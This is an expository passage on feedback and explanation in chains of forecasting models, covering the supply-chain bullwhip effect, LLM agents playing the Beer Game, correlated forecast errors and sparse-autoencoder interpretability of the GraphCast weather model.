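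At ECMWF, errors in AIFS forecasts don't return to the AIFS as training data, because the IFS supplies the short forecasts for the analysis. Such errors would return if a weather centre used an AI model to produce its analyses and then trained the next version on them. *Development of an offline and online hybrid model* presents a similar step, updating the reanalysis with the trained model, as a way to reduce the biases left by the physics model. Elliott and colleagues' results suggest that this could work where the trained model is clearly better than the physics model, and that a centre should check the lowest levels and the polar regions separately before training on the new data.

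## When many companies' forecasting systems react to one another

Feedback loops can also run between companies. A wholesaler's program forecasts demand from the orders shops place, and a manufacturer's program forecasts it from the wholesaler's orders. The best-known result is the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than sales and the variation grows at each step from shop to factory. The name comes from Procter & Gamble, whose managers noticed that parents bought nappies at a steady rate while distributors' orders swung widely. The effect is emergent behaviour as defined earlier, because it can arise even when every firm forecasts sensibly and nobody wants the swings.

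### How a busy week grows on its way to the factory

Suppose a shop usually sells 100 boxes a week. It forecasts demand as the average of the last five weeks and aims to have two weeks of forecast demand in stock or on order. One week it sells 110. The forecast rises by 2 boxes and the target by 4, so the shop orders 114. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 4 and the shop orders 96. If the wholesaler and the manufacturer apply the same rule to the orders they receive, the wholesaler's orders rise to about 120 and later fall to 89, and the manufacturer's orders for materials rise to 127 and fall to 76.

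Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, calculate the size of the effect for such a rule. Let $D_t$ be the demand in week $t$, independent from week to week, $p$ the number of weeks in the average and $L$ the lead time, the number of weeks the target has to cover. If the firm holds no extra safety stock, its order is

$$q_t = \left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)D_{t-1} - \frac{L}{p}\,D_{t-p-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(D)} = 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}.$$

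With $L = 2$ and $p = 5$, orders have 2.12 times the variance of sales. If the firm also adjusts a safety stock to its recent forecast errors, the formula becomes a lower bound. The derivation assumes a fixed lead time and free returns of surplus stock, but simulations suggest that the free returns make little difference.

For three such firms in a row that don't share demand data, the lower bound is 2.12 × 2.12 × 2.12, or about 9.5. The exact figure without safety stock is higher, about 13.5, because a firm that places a large order tends to place a small one five weeks later, and the next firm's rule amplifies that pattern.

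If all three firms forecast from the shop's sales instead, the lead times add up to 6 weeks and the ratio is 1 + 12/5 + 72/25 = 6.28. Sharing data therefore reduces the effect in this example but doesn't remove it. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of five also lowers a single firm's ratio, from 2.12 to 1.22, but the forecast then takes 20 weeks to catch up fully with a lasting change in demand.

### Four causes

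The management researcher John Sterman blamed the bullwhip effect on human error. He studied the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Players tend to overlook goods they have ordered but not yet received, so they order too much. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, accept this but prove that rational firms can produce the effect too. They start with a firm that never updates its forecast, can always get supplies, pays no fixed cost per order and faces constant prices. Its orders match its sales exactly. Dropping any one of these conditions makes orders vary more than sales.

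Updating the forecast matters most for prediction systems. Suppose half of any departure from average demand carries over to the next week. With the best possible forecast and two weeks to cover, Lee and colleagues' formula gives orders a variance 2.3 times that of sales. The five-week average is a less accurate forecast, but for the same demand Chen and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of only 2.1. A better forecast for the shop can therefore make its orders to the supplier less steady, much as in a self-defeating improvement. When demand is independent from week to week, the best forecast never changes and there is no amplification. The ratio of 2.12 in the first example comes entirely from changing the forecast in response to chance variation.

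Shortages also give companies a reason to exaggerate their orders. Suppose two retailers need 100 boxes each, but the manufacturer has only 150 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 100, each gets 75. If one orders 200 instead, it gets 100 and the other gets 50. The manufacturer's forecasting program then learns from orders that overstate demand. General Motors avoided this problem by allocating scarce cars according to dealers' past sales.

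Firms also save up their orders to cut delivery and paperwork costs. For example, 20 shops might each sell an average of 10 boxes a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and order every fifth day. Their combined sales then have a standard deviation of 13 boxes a day. The standard deviation of their combined orders is 90 if each shop's ordering day is random, 400 if they all order on the same day, and 13 if four shops order each day. A supplier can therefore remove this part of the effect by giving each shop a regular delivery day and spreading those days evenly.

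Finally, discounts lead retailers to stock up while prices are low and then order little. A supplier can prevent this by keeping its prices constant.

### How large the effect is in practice

*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variance of goods flowing into US industries with that of their sales. Wholesale industries amplified variation, but retail industries generally did not, nor did most manufacturing industries. Industries with strongly seasonal demand tended to smooth it. A toy maker, for example, can build up stock ahead of a predictably busy December. Of the 75 industries, 39 amplified variation in the raw data and 61 did so after the researchers removed the seasonal pattern.

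Swings at different firms can cancel out in industry totals, so *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) examines 4,689 individual public US companies between 1974 and 2008. About two thirds amplified variation. The average amplification was 15.8% of the variability of demand and the median was 6.7%, compared with 112% in the shop example. The gap is partly due to the data, which are quarterly totals for whole companies. The shop's orders of 114 and 96 could fall in the same quarter and largely offset each other. The average amplification was also a third lower in 1995–2008 than in the previous two decades, but comparing the periods doesn't show why.

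More detailed data show larger effects. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), a textbook overview, gives an example in which production orders have 7.68 times the variance of demand. *Production Smoothing and the Bullwhip Effect* examined 162 car models and found that production was more variable than sales for 99% of them, and 2.2 times as variable on average. Production varied this much even though manufacturers smoothed it by at least 5% for three quarters of the models. Without deliberate smoothing, it would have been 22% more variable on average.

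Steadier orders do not always lower a supply chain's total cost. Chen and Samroengraja (2004), in *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs*, compared two ordering policies for a chain of retailers and their supplier. One policy often made the retailers' combined orders much less volatile, but the other had a lower total cost in many of the examples. A company that wants to reduce the bullwhip effect should therefore measure costs along the chain as well as the variance of its orders.

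### Machine-learned forecasts and AI ordering agents

A machine-learned forecast could reduce the bullwhip effect by treating a busy week as chance, or increase it by reacting to every new figure. *Contextual Deconvolution for Variance-Stable Demand Sensing* (2026) argues that standard retail models leave more volatility in forecasts than necessary because they don't separate short-lived shocks from lasting changes. The usual scores don't measure this volatility. Suppose demand is 100 boxes every week. One program always forecasts 102, and another alternates between 98 and 102. Both have an RMSE of 2. If the stock target is two weeks of forecast demand, the first program leads to orders of 100 every week, while the second leads to orders that alternate between 92 and 108.

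Companies can also let an AI agent make the ordering decision itself. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had large language models play all four roles in the Beer Game. Only the retailer sees customer demand, which in the standard game starts at 4 cases a week and later rises to 8. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times, with each run lasting 25 simulated weeks, and added up the costs of storage and late deliveries.

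| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without any special training, Qwen-3 4B's average cost was 77% below that of student teams playing under the same conditions. But the same agents with the same demand could place very different orders from one run to the next. The differences were small for the retailer, larger for the wholesaler and largest for the distributor and the factory, and they grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. For an order $q$ and a sequence of customer demand $D$, they divide the variance into two parts:

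$$\text{Var}(q) = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[q \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(q \mid D)\big].$$

The first part comes from changes in demand, and the second from the agents' own inconsistency. When the researchers held demand at 4 cases every week, which removes the first part, orders still varied widely further up the chain. A little randomness is enough to cause this. For example, if each agent adds a variance of 1 and multiplies the variance it receives by 2.12, the four agents' orders have variances of 1, 3.1, 7.6 and 17.1.

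Taking a majority vote among 10 or even 100 answers for each order didn't make the agents consistent. Long and colleagues conclude that the problem is the models' ordering policy, which overreacts to late deliveries and neglects goods already on the way. Sterman saw the second fault in human players too.

Limiting each agent's spending to twice the value of total demand worked better. It cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%. In an earlier test in the same paper, a budget limit saved this model an average of only 3%, so the benefit may depend heavily on how the limit is set. A limit tight enough to stop panic buying could also stop an agent from responding to a real surge in demand.

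Training gave the best results, but only when the four agents learned together. The researchers trained one shared model on the experience of all four positions, then ran a separate copy at each position using only local information. When they trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs, the chain performed worse than with no training. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the whole chain. But in their best joint training they also scored each agent on its own later costs, so the gain probably came from pooling experience rather than from rewarding a low total cost across the chain. Competing companies might find pooling difficult because they would have to share their records.

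Giving every agent the current customer demand cut average costs by 7% for Qwen-3 4B, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick. Adding five weeks of history and a volatility analysis helped an older model, but the newer ones did worse with these additions than with current demand alone. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found similarly mixed results when it gave six language models information about stock levels along the chain. Order variance fell significantly for three, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, but not for GPT-4 or two versions of Qwen. In the original experiment with people, the same information had reduced the bullwhip effect.

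These experiments do not show whether AI generally dampens or amplifies the bullwhip effect. The Beer Game has one product and very simple demand, and the main comparison is with students, not with the ordering formulas that many companies already use. The differences between runs are the more useful finding for a company considering such agents, because an ordinary formula always gives the same order for the same data.

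### Crowding through shared predictions

Companies can disturb one another's forecasts without trading with each other. Suppose a hundred ships a week choose between two ports, A and B, each of which can unload 50. Every ship's program picks the port that had the shorter queue last week. If that was A, all hundred ships go there and 50 wait. B now has no queue, so the next hundred ships go to B while A clears its backlog. The queue moves to the other port every week and half the ships wait, although an even split would leave no queue.

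A more accurate forecast can't solve this if every ship receives it and reacts in the same way. If the forecast shows a shorter queue at A, every ship goes to A and the forecast turns out wrong. Only a forecast of equal queues can come true, and it gives ships no reason to prefer one port. The harm depends on how many ships follow the forecast. If 20 do and the other 80 split evenly, one port gets 60 ships and only 10 have to wait.

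One remedy is to vary the advice. If the program picks a port for each ship at random, about 4 ships have to wait in the first week instead of 50. Bookable arrival slots can reduce this to zero if the ports coordinate them and ships keep to their times.

Road navigation has a similar problem. In January 2018 Leonia, a small town in New Jersey near the George Washington Bridge, closed many of its side streets to non-residents at rush hour because navigation apps were directing commuters through them. The closure is evidence that shared advice can move traffic onto unsuitable roads, but it doesn't show how much time drivers gained or lost overall. Apps update their travel times every few minutes, which should limit swings like the one in the port example.

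Serving ships in order of arrival can make crowding at a port worse, because a forecast of congestion gives each captain a reason to hurry and get ahead of the others. The previous section's port example assumed that ships slow down when a port predicts a long wait. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach served container ships in order of arrival until November 2021, when dozens of ships were waiting off the coast. The new system based a ship's place in the queue on when it left its previous port, so crossing the Pacific faster no longer improved its place.

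A ship can save a lot of fuel by sailing more slowly instead of arriving early and waiting. A ship that sails 3,600 nautical miles at 15 knots arrives after 240 hours. If it then has to wait 60 hours, it could have sailed at 12 knots and started unloading at the same time. Since power rises roughly with the cube of speed, the slower voyage needs about 36% less fuel.

### When everyone has the same error

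Firms that use the same forecast also fail together, even if they never compete for a berth or a road. Suppose 100 shops each make their own demand forecasts, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 boxes. The shops' errors partly cancel, so the error in their total has a standard deviation of only 100. Now they all buy a forecast whose errors are half as large but identical for every shop. Each shop is better off, but the error in the total rises to 500, and the wholesaler has to absorb it. For $n$ shops whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total error is

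$$n\sigma^2\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big).$$

If the shops bought equally accurate forecasts whose errors had a correlation of only 0.2, the standard deviation of the total error would be about 228, which is less than half the figure for the shared forecast but more than double the original figure.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied a related problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two employers choose from the same applicants, using either their own judgement or a shared ranking program that is more accurate. They prove that each employer can do better by using the program, whatever the other does, even though the two together hire worse applicants than if both had used their own judgement. When both use the program, an applicant it underrates gets no second opinion. This loss can occur without a sudden breakdown of the program. The result doesn't show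 that such losses are common, and a large enough gain in accuracy outweighs them.

A more accurate shared forecast is usually worth having when each user is affected only by its own errors. A farmer deciding whether to protect a crop from frost gains little from a neighbour's forecast being wrong on a different night. Sharing a forecast is riskier when users rely on the same reserves. Suppose ten retailers each run short in 10% of weeks, independently. If a shared forecast cuts this to 5% but makes them all run short in the same weeks, the average number of shortages halves. But the chance that more than half of the retailers run short in the same week rises from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 20, and a wholesaler's emergency stock may not cover that many at once.

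Forecasts bought from different suppliers can still be wrong at the same time, since even AI weather models from different developers tended to miss the same record-breaking events. A wholesaler that wants to protect itself against these shared errors should measure how often its customers' forecasts have been wrong in the same weeks, and hold enough reserve stock for such weeks.

The remedies for the bullwhip effect and for correlated error partly conflict. Lee and colleagues point out that firms with the same sales data can still amplify variation if they forecast in different ways, so they suggest letting one member of a supply chain forecast and order for the others. Procter & Gamble managed Walmart's nappy stocks this way. But if one program did this for every competing chain, a single error would affect them all. A reasonable compromise is to share one forecast within each supply chain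 but keep competing chains' forecasts independent, especially where the chains depend on the same emergency supplies.

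## How far such stacks can be explained

A wholesaler can find out that its customers' forecasts fail in the same weeks without knowing why. Explaining a stack can mean explaining what one of its models has learned, which component caused a particular output, or why the whole chain behaves as it does. Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others. For example, researchers have found a pattern inside GraphCast that follows hurricanes, but this doesn't explain why GraphCast's forecasts got worse when ECMWF improved its analysis.

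### What one model represents

GraphCast converts a weather map into an internal state on a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe. The state at each point is a list of 512 numbers. Sixteen layers update each point's list using information from nearby and distant points, and a decoder turns the result back into a weather map.

A single number in the list rarely has one clear meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026) reports that, in a smaller version of GraphCast, number 360 responds to troughs of low pressure in the middle latitudes but is also often strongly active over most of Africa. Researchers therefore look for combinations of numbers that have a clearer meaning.

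A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such combinations. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained one on GraphCast's states after the eighth layer. Let $v$ be the state at one mesh point. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed offset $b$ and calculates 4,096 scores, one for each feature. It keeps the 32 highest and sets the others to zero. It then multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, which is itself a list of 512 numbers, and adds up the results:

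$$\alpha = \text{Top}_{32}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}\,\alpha + b.$$

The list $\alpha$ contains the features' activations, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are their directions. Training adjusts both matrices to make the rebuilt state $\hat v$ as close as possible to $v$. MacMillan and Ouellette trained the autoencoder on 2.39 billion states from 40 years of ERA5 weather, with no hurricane labels. The limit of 32 is essential because without it, any 512 independent directions could rebuild every state exactly, even if they meant nothing.

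In a small example, each state has two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features, only one of which is active at a time. The features' directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with no offset, and each score measures how far the state extends in that feature's direction. The state (3, 4) has scores of 3, 4 and 5. The autoencoder keeps only the highest score, 5, and rebuilds the state exactly as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). If the two numbers are in this ratio only in storms, the third feature identifies storms, although neither number does so by itself.

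### Features that match the weather

To find a feature for tropical cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette compared each feature with maps from 2019 to 2021 on which people had marked the cyclones. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If a cyclone covers 40 mesh points and a feature is active at 40 points, 20 of them inside the cyclone, the score is 2 × 20/(40 + 40) = 0.5.

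The best feature scored 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best of the 512 original numbers. A score of 0.48 is a close match for something so rare, since only about one mesh point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone. But no feature scored above 0.1 for blocking, in which an area of high pressure stalls and holds up the usual movement of the weather.

For atmospheric rivers, one of the original numbers already scored 0.30. *GraphCast* (2022) describes these rivers as narrow regions that carry most of the water vapour moving towards the poles across the middle latitudes. Their strength depends on both wind and humidity, because moist air that hardly moves carries little vapour. GraphCast handles the two as separate variables, and nobody trained it to identify atmospheric rivers. In *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (2026), Mathai, Higgins and colleagues found features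 that follow a river's intensity and persist through the network's layers, as Liu, Li and colleagues report in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026).

A correlation of this kind shows that the network's state contains information about cyclones or rivers, but not that the network uses the information or that the feature represents what it is labelled as. Two of MacMillan and Ouellette's features rise and fall with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's variables. The network may have inferred the ice from other data, but a feature that tracked anything with a strong yearly cycle near the poles would also correlate with ice extent. Checking the features in years with unusually little ice for the season would be a stricter test.

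MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast network with random weights. Its features had daily and yearly cycles too, because the weather data contain them. The trained network's features looked much more like weather patterns, but the comparison shows that a yearly cycle alone is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

### Changing a feature during a forecast

To test whether the network uses a feature, researchers can change its activation and let the forecast continue. MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied the activation of their cyclone feature by $1+\gamma$ and left everything else alone, including the part of the state that the autoencoder can't rebuild. With $\alpha_f$ for the feature's activation and $w_f$ for its direction, the new state is

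$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \gamma\,\alpha_f\,w_f.$$

In the miniature example, $\gamma = 0.1$ changes the state from (3, 4) to (3.3, 4.4).

They did this at every step of ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida from 28 August 2021, with seven values of $\gamma$ between −0.5 and 0.5. Higher values made the forecast hurricane stronger, and at 0.5 it intensified beyond what is physically possible. With the other values, the storm kept roughly the same track and weakened over land, and after moderate changes its winds still balanced the pressure differences around the eye. The other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

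The later layers therefore respond to this direction, which correlation could not have shown. But a push of the same size in another direction might also have changed the storm. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, therefore compared the effects of different features from MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder. They chose one associated with rising air in thunderstorms and one associated with rotation near the surface. In four-day forecasts of seven rapidly strengthening cyclones, they reduced each feature to its usual level in the same place and season without a storm. Central pressure then fell by a median of 2.5 hPa less when they reduced the convection feature and 3.0 hPa less when they reduced the rotation feature. Reducing control features that were active about equally often worldwide lessened the fall by under 0.1 hPa.

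The controls are weaker evidence than they seem. Inside the storms, they were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so removing them took away little activation.

GraphCast tends to underestimate how fast such storms strengthen, so Gu and Last also tried to correct this by amplifying the two features. When they picked the best strength for each storm afterwards, amplifying the convection feature reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51%. A forecaster couldn't do this, because the best strength differed from storm to storm. When they set the strength for each storm using only the other six, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the unchanged forecast's 6.4 hPa. Amplifying the rotation feature did reduce the error in this test, to a median of 2.5 hPa.

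A correction that did not use anything from inside the network did slightly better still, with a median error of 2.3 hPa. It added the average error of the other six storms to the forecast pressure. This changes only the reported pressure, whereas amplifying a feature changes the whole forecast storm. All these errors are measured against ERA5, whose central pressures for the seven storms are more than 40 hPa too high, so none of the corrections brings the forecast close to the real storm.

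Gu and Last also found a feature that matters to the forecast but has no obvious meaning. When they rotated the input weather around the globe, six features stayed at the same mesh points instead of moving with the weather. Removing one of them increased the two-day error in the height of the 500 hPa surface by 19%, while removing an ordinary feature that covered a similar area made almost no difference. Many of the other mesh features had smaller effects.

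The mesh feature may help carry information between regions. Or later layers may just be tuned to its presence, much as Hapag-Lloyd's combined model is tuned to the Berth model's usual error. Replacing the feature with its average value at each point, instead of zero, would help separate these explanations. If the forecast stayed accurate, the feature's daily changes would carry little information that the forecast needs.

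### Repeating the training

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, so another run may find different features. Liu and colleagues therefore trained five autoencoders on each of GraphCast's 16 layers and compared their features with the records of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. In their main run at the eighth layer, the best feature had a median F1 score of 0.512, and the next best had 0.203. Across the five runs at that layer, the best feature's score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the next best ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. A researcher who had trained only the autoencoder with the smallest lead would probably not have singled out one cyclone feature.

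All five autoencoders analysed the same states, so a lower score doesn't mean that GraphCast contains less information about cyclones. The information may be spread over more features. Feature numbers also can't be compared across runs. Feature 1710 follows Arctic sea ice in MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder, but in Liu and colleagues' main run it is the second-best match for the position of cyclones.

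A looser pattern did recur in all five runs. Several features matched a cyclone's position, several matched the shape of its pressure field, and a smaller group matched both. Liu and colleagues measured how widely such a match is spread with an effective number of features,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total match. It is 1 if one feature has the whole match and 4 if four features have equal shares. For the main run, it was 18.5 for position and 59.5 for the shape of the pressure field.

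In each of the first seven layers, the best feature matched the cyclone's current position at least as well as its position six hours later. From the eighth layer on, it matched the later position better. Since GraphCast forecasts six hours ahead, this suggests that the features follow the forecast as the network builds it.

Repeating the training shows that a result is not an accident of one autoencoder, but it can't show that the network uses the features, because five autoencoders could all find a pattern that later layers ignore. Liu and colleagues make this point about their own results and say that only interventions could show whether the network uses the features.

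Evidence from a second weather model is more limited. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, studied a small model called SONNY with a new kind of autoencoder, KAN-SAE, in which each feature learns its own response curve. KAN-SAE had 975 live features (ones the autoencoder uses) out of 1,024, compared with 566 for a standard design, but the two counts used different criteria. MacMillan and Ouellette had also tried that type of standard design and given it up, partly because of dead features, so the comparison doesn't show that KAN-SAE would beat the method they chose instead.

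Cheon found one feature that was most active during the European heatwave of June 2019 and another that tracked Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018. Adding the heatwave feature's direction to the network's state raised forecast temperatures in Europe by up to 1.4 °C on average, and by over 3 °C in parts of France and Spain. The paper's abstract says such experiments confirmed the typhoon feature, but the experiments it describes changed only the heatwave feature.

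| Study | Features matched to | Effect of changing a feature | New training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacMillan and Ouellette | Cyclones, atmospheric rivers, sea ice and others | Stronger or weaker cyclones | Different settings only |
| Liu and colleagues | Position, intensity and pressure field of cyclones | Not tested | Five for each layer |
| Cheon | A heatwave and a typhoon | Warmer heatwave | None reported |
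| Gu and Last | Convection and rotation | Stronger or weaker cyclones, with controls | None reported |

None of these studies changed the matching features from several training runs to see whether the forecasts respond in the same way. A consistent response across runs would be the most convincing evidence that a feature reflects how GraphCast works rather than how one autoencoder happened to divide up its state.

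The main interventions on GraphCast also took place at a single layer, while the forecast takes shape throughout the network. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) turned the state after each layer of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather into a weather map. Because the decoder expects a state from the last layer, they trained a simple conversion for each earlier layer. In all three models, the forecast improved from layer to layer, with large weather patterns changing first and finer ones later. Even when they skipped all the layers between the encoder and decoder, the result was more than a copy of the input, so the encoder and decoder also help make the forecast. Some of that effect could come from the added conversion, which they trained to imitate the final state.

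Even a complete list of what a model represents wouldn't show what the next program does with it. Ioannou-Nikolaides and Bonnet-Guerrini (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders for a neutrino foundation model*, study a network trained on data from the IceCube neutrino telescope and ask separately what it contains and whether later tasks use it. In shipping, a routing program receives GraphCast's wind forecasts but not its internal states. A cyclone feature inside GraphCast can change a ship's route only if it changes the forecast winds enough for the program to rank another route first.

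### Which component caused an output

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a result among the parts that produced it. Suppose a team has made $n$ updates to a stack, and let $c(S)$ be the cost when only the updates in the set $S$ are in place. Update $i$'s Shapley value is the cost that it adds, averaged over every order in which the team could have made the updates:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[c(S\cup\{i\}) - c(S)\big].$$

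The values always add up to the total change in cost. For example, one update might make the Berth model predict stays 6 hours too short, and another might make the Transit model predict crossings 10 hours too short. If their effects add, the method attributes 6 hours to the first update and 10 to the second.

The method is less helpful when the updates interact. Suppose two programs warn a captain about crowded ports, and an update to each makes that program miss the same kind of congestion. If only one program is updated, the other still gives the warning and the ship isn't delayed. If both are updated, the captain gets no warning and the ship waits 10 hours. Whichever update comes first adds no delay and the second adds 10 hours, so averaging over the two orders attributes 5 hours to each.

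This charge of 5 hours hides the fact that only the combination does harm. Two other situations lead to exactly the same charges.

| Situation | Update A alone | Update B alone | Both | Charge to each | Hours saved by reversing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each update does separate harm | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the combination does harm | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Either update does all the harm | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

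A manager who saw only the charges would expect to save 5 hours by reversing one update, which is right only in the first row. The missing information is the interaction,

$$c(\{A,B\}) - c(\{A\}) - c(\{B\}) + c(\varnothing),$$

which is 0, 10 and −10 hours in the three rows. The researchers who studied the captioning system had a similar difficulty when they could not separate its three components' contributions to an error.

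Teams should therefore report interactions between updates alongside Shapley values, but the number of combinations doubles with each update, so ten updates have 1,024. Testing the original system, each update alone and each pair takes only 56 runs, but would miss harm that appears only when three or more updates are combined.

Shapley values can also divide the difference between a prediction and a comparison case, such as a normal voyage, among the model's inputs, such as wind and current. In a long chain of models, this can require very many model runs. It may also be impossible if different companies own the models, as when a bank bases a loan decision on another company's credit score.

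Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) proposed a faster method in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*. It starts with the last model and passes each share of the result back to the model before it. Let $y_j$ be an output of the upstream model and $y'_j$ its value in the comparison case. If the downstream model attributes an amount $\psi_j$ to that output, and the upstream model attributes $\phi_{ij}$ of the difference $y_j - y'_j$ to input $i$, then the input's share of the final result is

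$$\phi_i = \sum_j \psi_j\,\frac{\phi_{ij}}{y_j - y'_j}.$$

Suppose an arrival model predicts a delay of 10 hours, 4 from the wind and 6 from the current, and a second model predicts $20,000 in extra port charges because of the delay. The method attributes $8,000 of the charges (40%) to the wind and $12,000 to the current. Each company can calculate the shares for its own model without revealing how the model works, as long as they all use the same comparison case. In tests with biological, health and financial data, the method explained predictions about as well as methods that treat the whole series as a black box, and was roughly ten times as fast.

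The faster method is an approximation. Say the port charges nothing for delays of up to 8 hours and 20,000 dollars for longer ones. Neither the wind nor the current alone would have led to a charge, so Shapley values for the whole chain would give each of them 10,000 dollars. The faster method still gives 8,000 and 12,000, because it divides the delay between them before it accounts for the threshold.

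Such explanations also apply to one case at a time. Tempest and colleagues note that attempts to apply game theory to AI weather models have remained specific to particular scenarios and models. Changing the comparison case changes the share credited to each input, and calculating these shares often requires mixing inputs from two cases. A program might combine the dry air of a desert with the wet soil of a flooded field, then run the weather model on a state that was absent from its training data.

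### Why the whole chain behaves as it does

Explaining a whole chain is harder partly because different organisations own its parts. MacMillan and Ouellette could examine GraphCast because Google DeepMind had published it. A shipping line that buys a commercial weather forecast gets wind speeds and wave heights but no access to the network that produced them. Even when a model has been published, forecasters may use a modified version. NOAA's AIGFS, for example, is a fine-tuned GraphCast, and features found in the original may not have the same effects after fine-tuning.

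Many chains also contain steps on which gradient-based explanations fail, because these explanations measure how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Suppose a routing program predicts 100.0 tonnes of fuel for route A and 100.1 for route B, and every 10 centimetres of extra wave height on route A adds 0.05 tonnes. If the waves are 10 centimetres higher, the ship still takes route A, but if they are 30 centimetres higher, it takes route B. A gradient would give wave height no influence on the choice of route, even though a slightly larger change in the waves changes that choice. Decision trees such as those in ecPoint have the same kind of threshold.

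Explanations are also least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, when users may need them most. The GraphCast autoencoders learned from states that the network produced from ERA5 input. The May 2026 upgrade gave GraphCast a different kind of analysis as input, which may produce states that the autoencoders' features describe poorly. In the miniature example, the unfamiliar state (4, −3) has scores of 4, −3 and 0. The autoencoder keeps the 4 and rebuilds the state as (4, 0), so the explanation omits the second number. Researchers can use a large rebuilding error to detect that something is missing, but not to learn what the missing part means.

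When a stack's decisions change its own data, part of the cause of its behaviour lies outside the programs. For the container carrier whose capacity kept shrinking, a perfect explanation of the forecasting program would correctly attribute each low forecast to the previous month's low loads, but it would leave out the customers the carrier turned away. To find the cause, someone has to trace several rounds of forecasts, capacity decisions and the loads that followed.

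Some behaviour of a whole chain can be explained simply, without details of its components. Fuel predictions for chosen routes are too low because the optimiser selects the lowest of several uncertain figures. A feature for this bias would be hard to find inside the fuel model, because its predictions may be unbiased over all routes. The bullwhip effect follows from the delivery time and from how strongly a firm's forecast reacts to new orders. These explanations apply to any model with the same kind of errors or reactions, so studying one network's features would add little. The false rain, however, depended on a link that one particular network had learned.

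A team can test where a behaviour comes from by replacing a component with another of similar accuracy. If the behaviour persists, the explanation probably lies in how the parts are connected, but if it disappears, the details of the original component matter.

### Finding a cause by swapping parts

Engineers can often find the cause of a fault without looking inside any network, by rerunning the chain with one component or input replaced and checking whether the fault disappears. ECMWF ran the same AI models from the old and the new analysis. Only the analysis differed, so it must have caused the change in the forecasts. Selz and Craig likewise ran the same networks on another processor and found that much of the networks' apparent butterfly effect was numerical noise.

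Swapping components also reveals interactions between them. Suppose a shipping line updates its weather forecast and its ship model, and measures the average error in arrival times for all four combinations of old and new versions.

| | Old ship model | New ship model |
|---|---|---|
| Old weather forecast | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| New weather forecast | 3 hours | 9 hours |

Each update helps alone, but together they more than double the original error. Shapley values would attribute 2.5 hours of added error to each update, which makes both look harmful. The four runs show that the line should keep either update and reverse the other, even if nobody knows why combining them increases the error.

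This is enough when the team still has the old versions, can run every combination on the same cases, and mainly wants to know what to reverse or repair. The list of possible causes must also be short. ECMWF identified the new analysis as the cause through its comparison, but that analysis contained many changes. To find out whether the new treatment of sea ice was responsible, ECMWF would have to produce analyses with and without that change. Users who receive only the finished analysis can't do this.

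A swap can mislead if the other components have adapted to the part it replaces. In the Hamburg example, a perfect Berth model makes the final prediction worse because the combined model still corrects for the old fault. The old pair does work better, but someone could wrongly conclude from the swap that the old Berth model was more accurate. Testing the old Berth model by itself would reveal its error.

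Replaying old records is not enough when decisions affect the data. An airline's bookings, for example, don't show which customers would have paid the high fare if no cheap seats had been left. To find out, the airline would have to change the number of seats it reserves for high-fare customers on real flights, preferably flights chosen at random.

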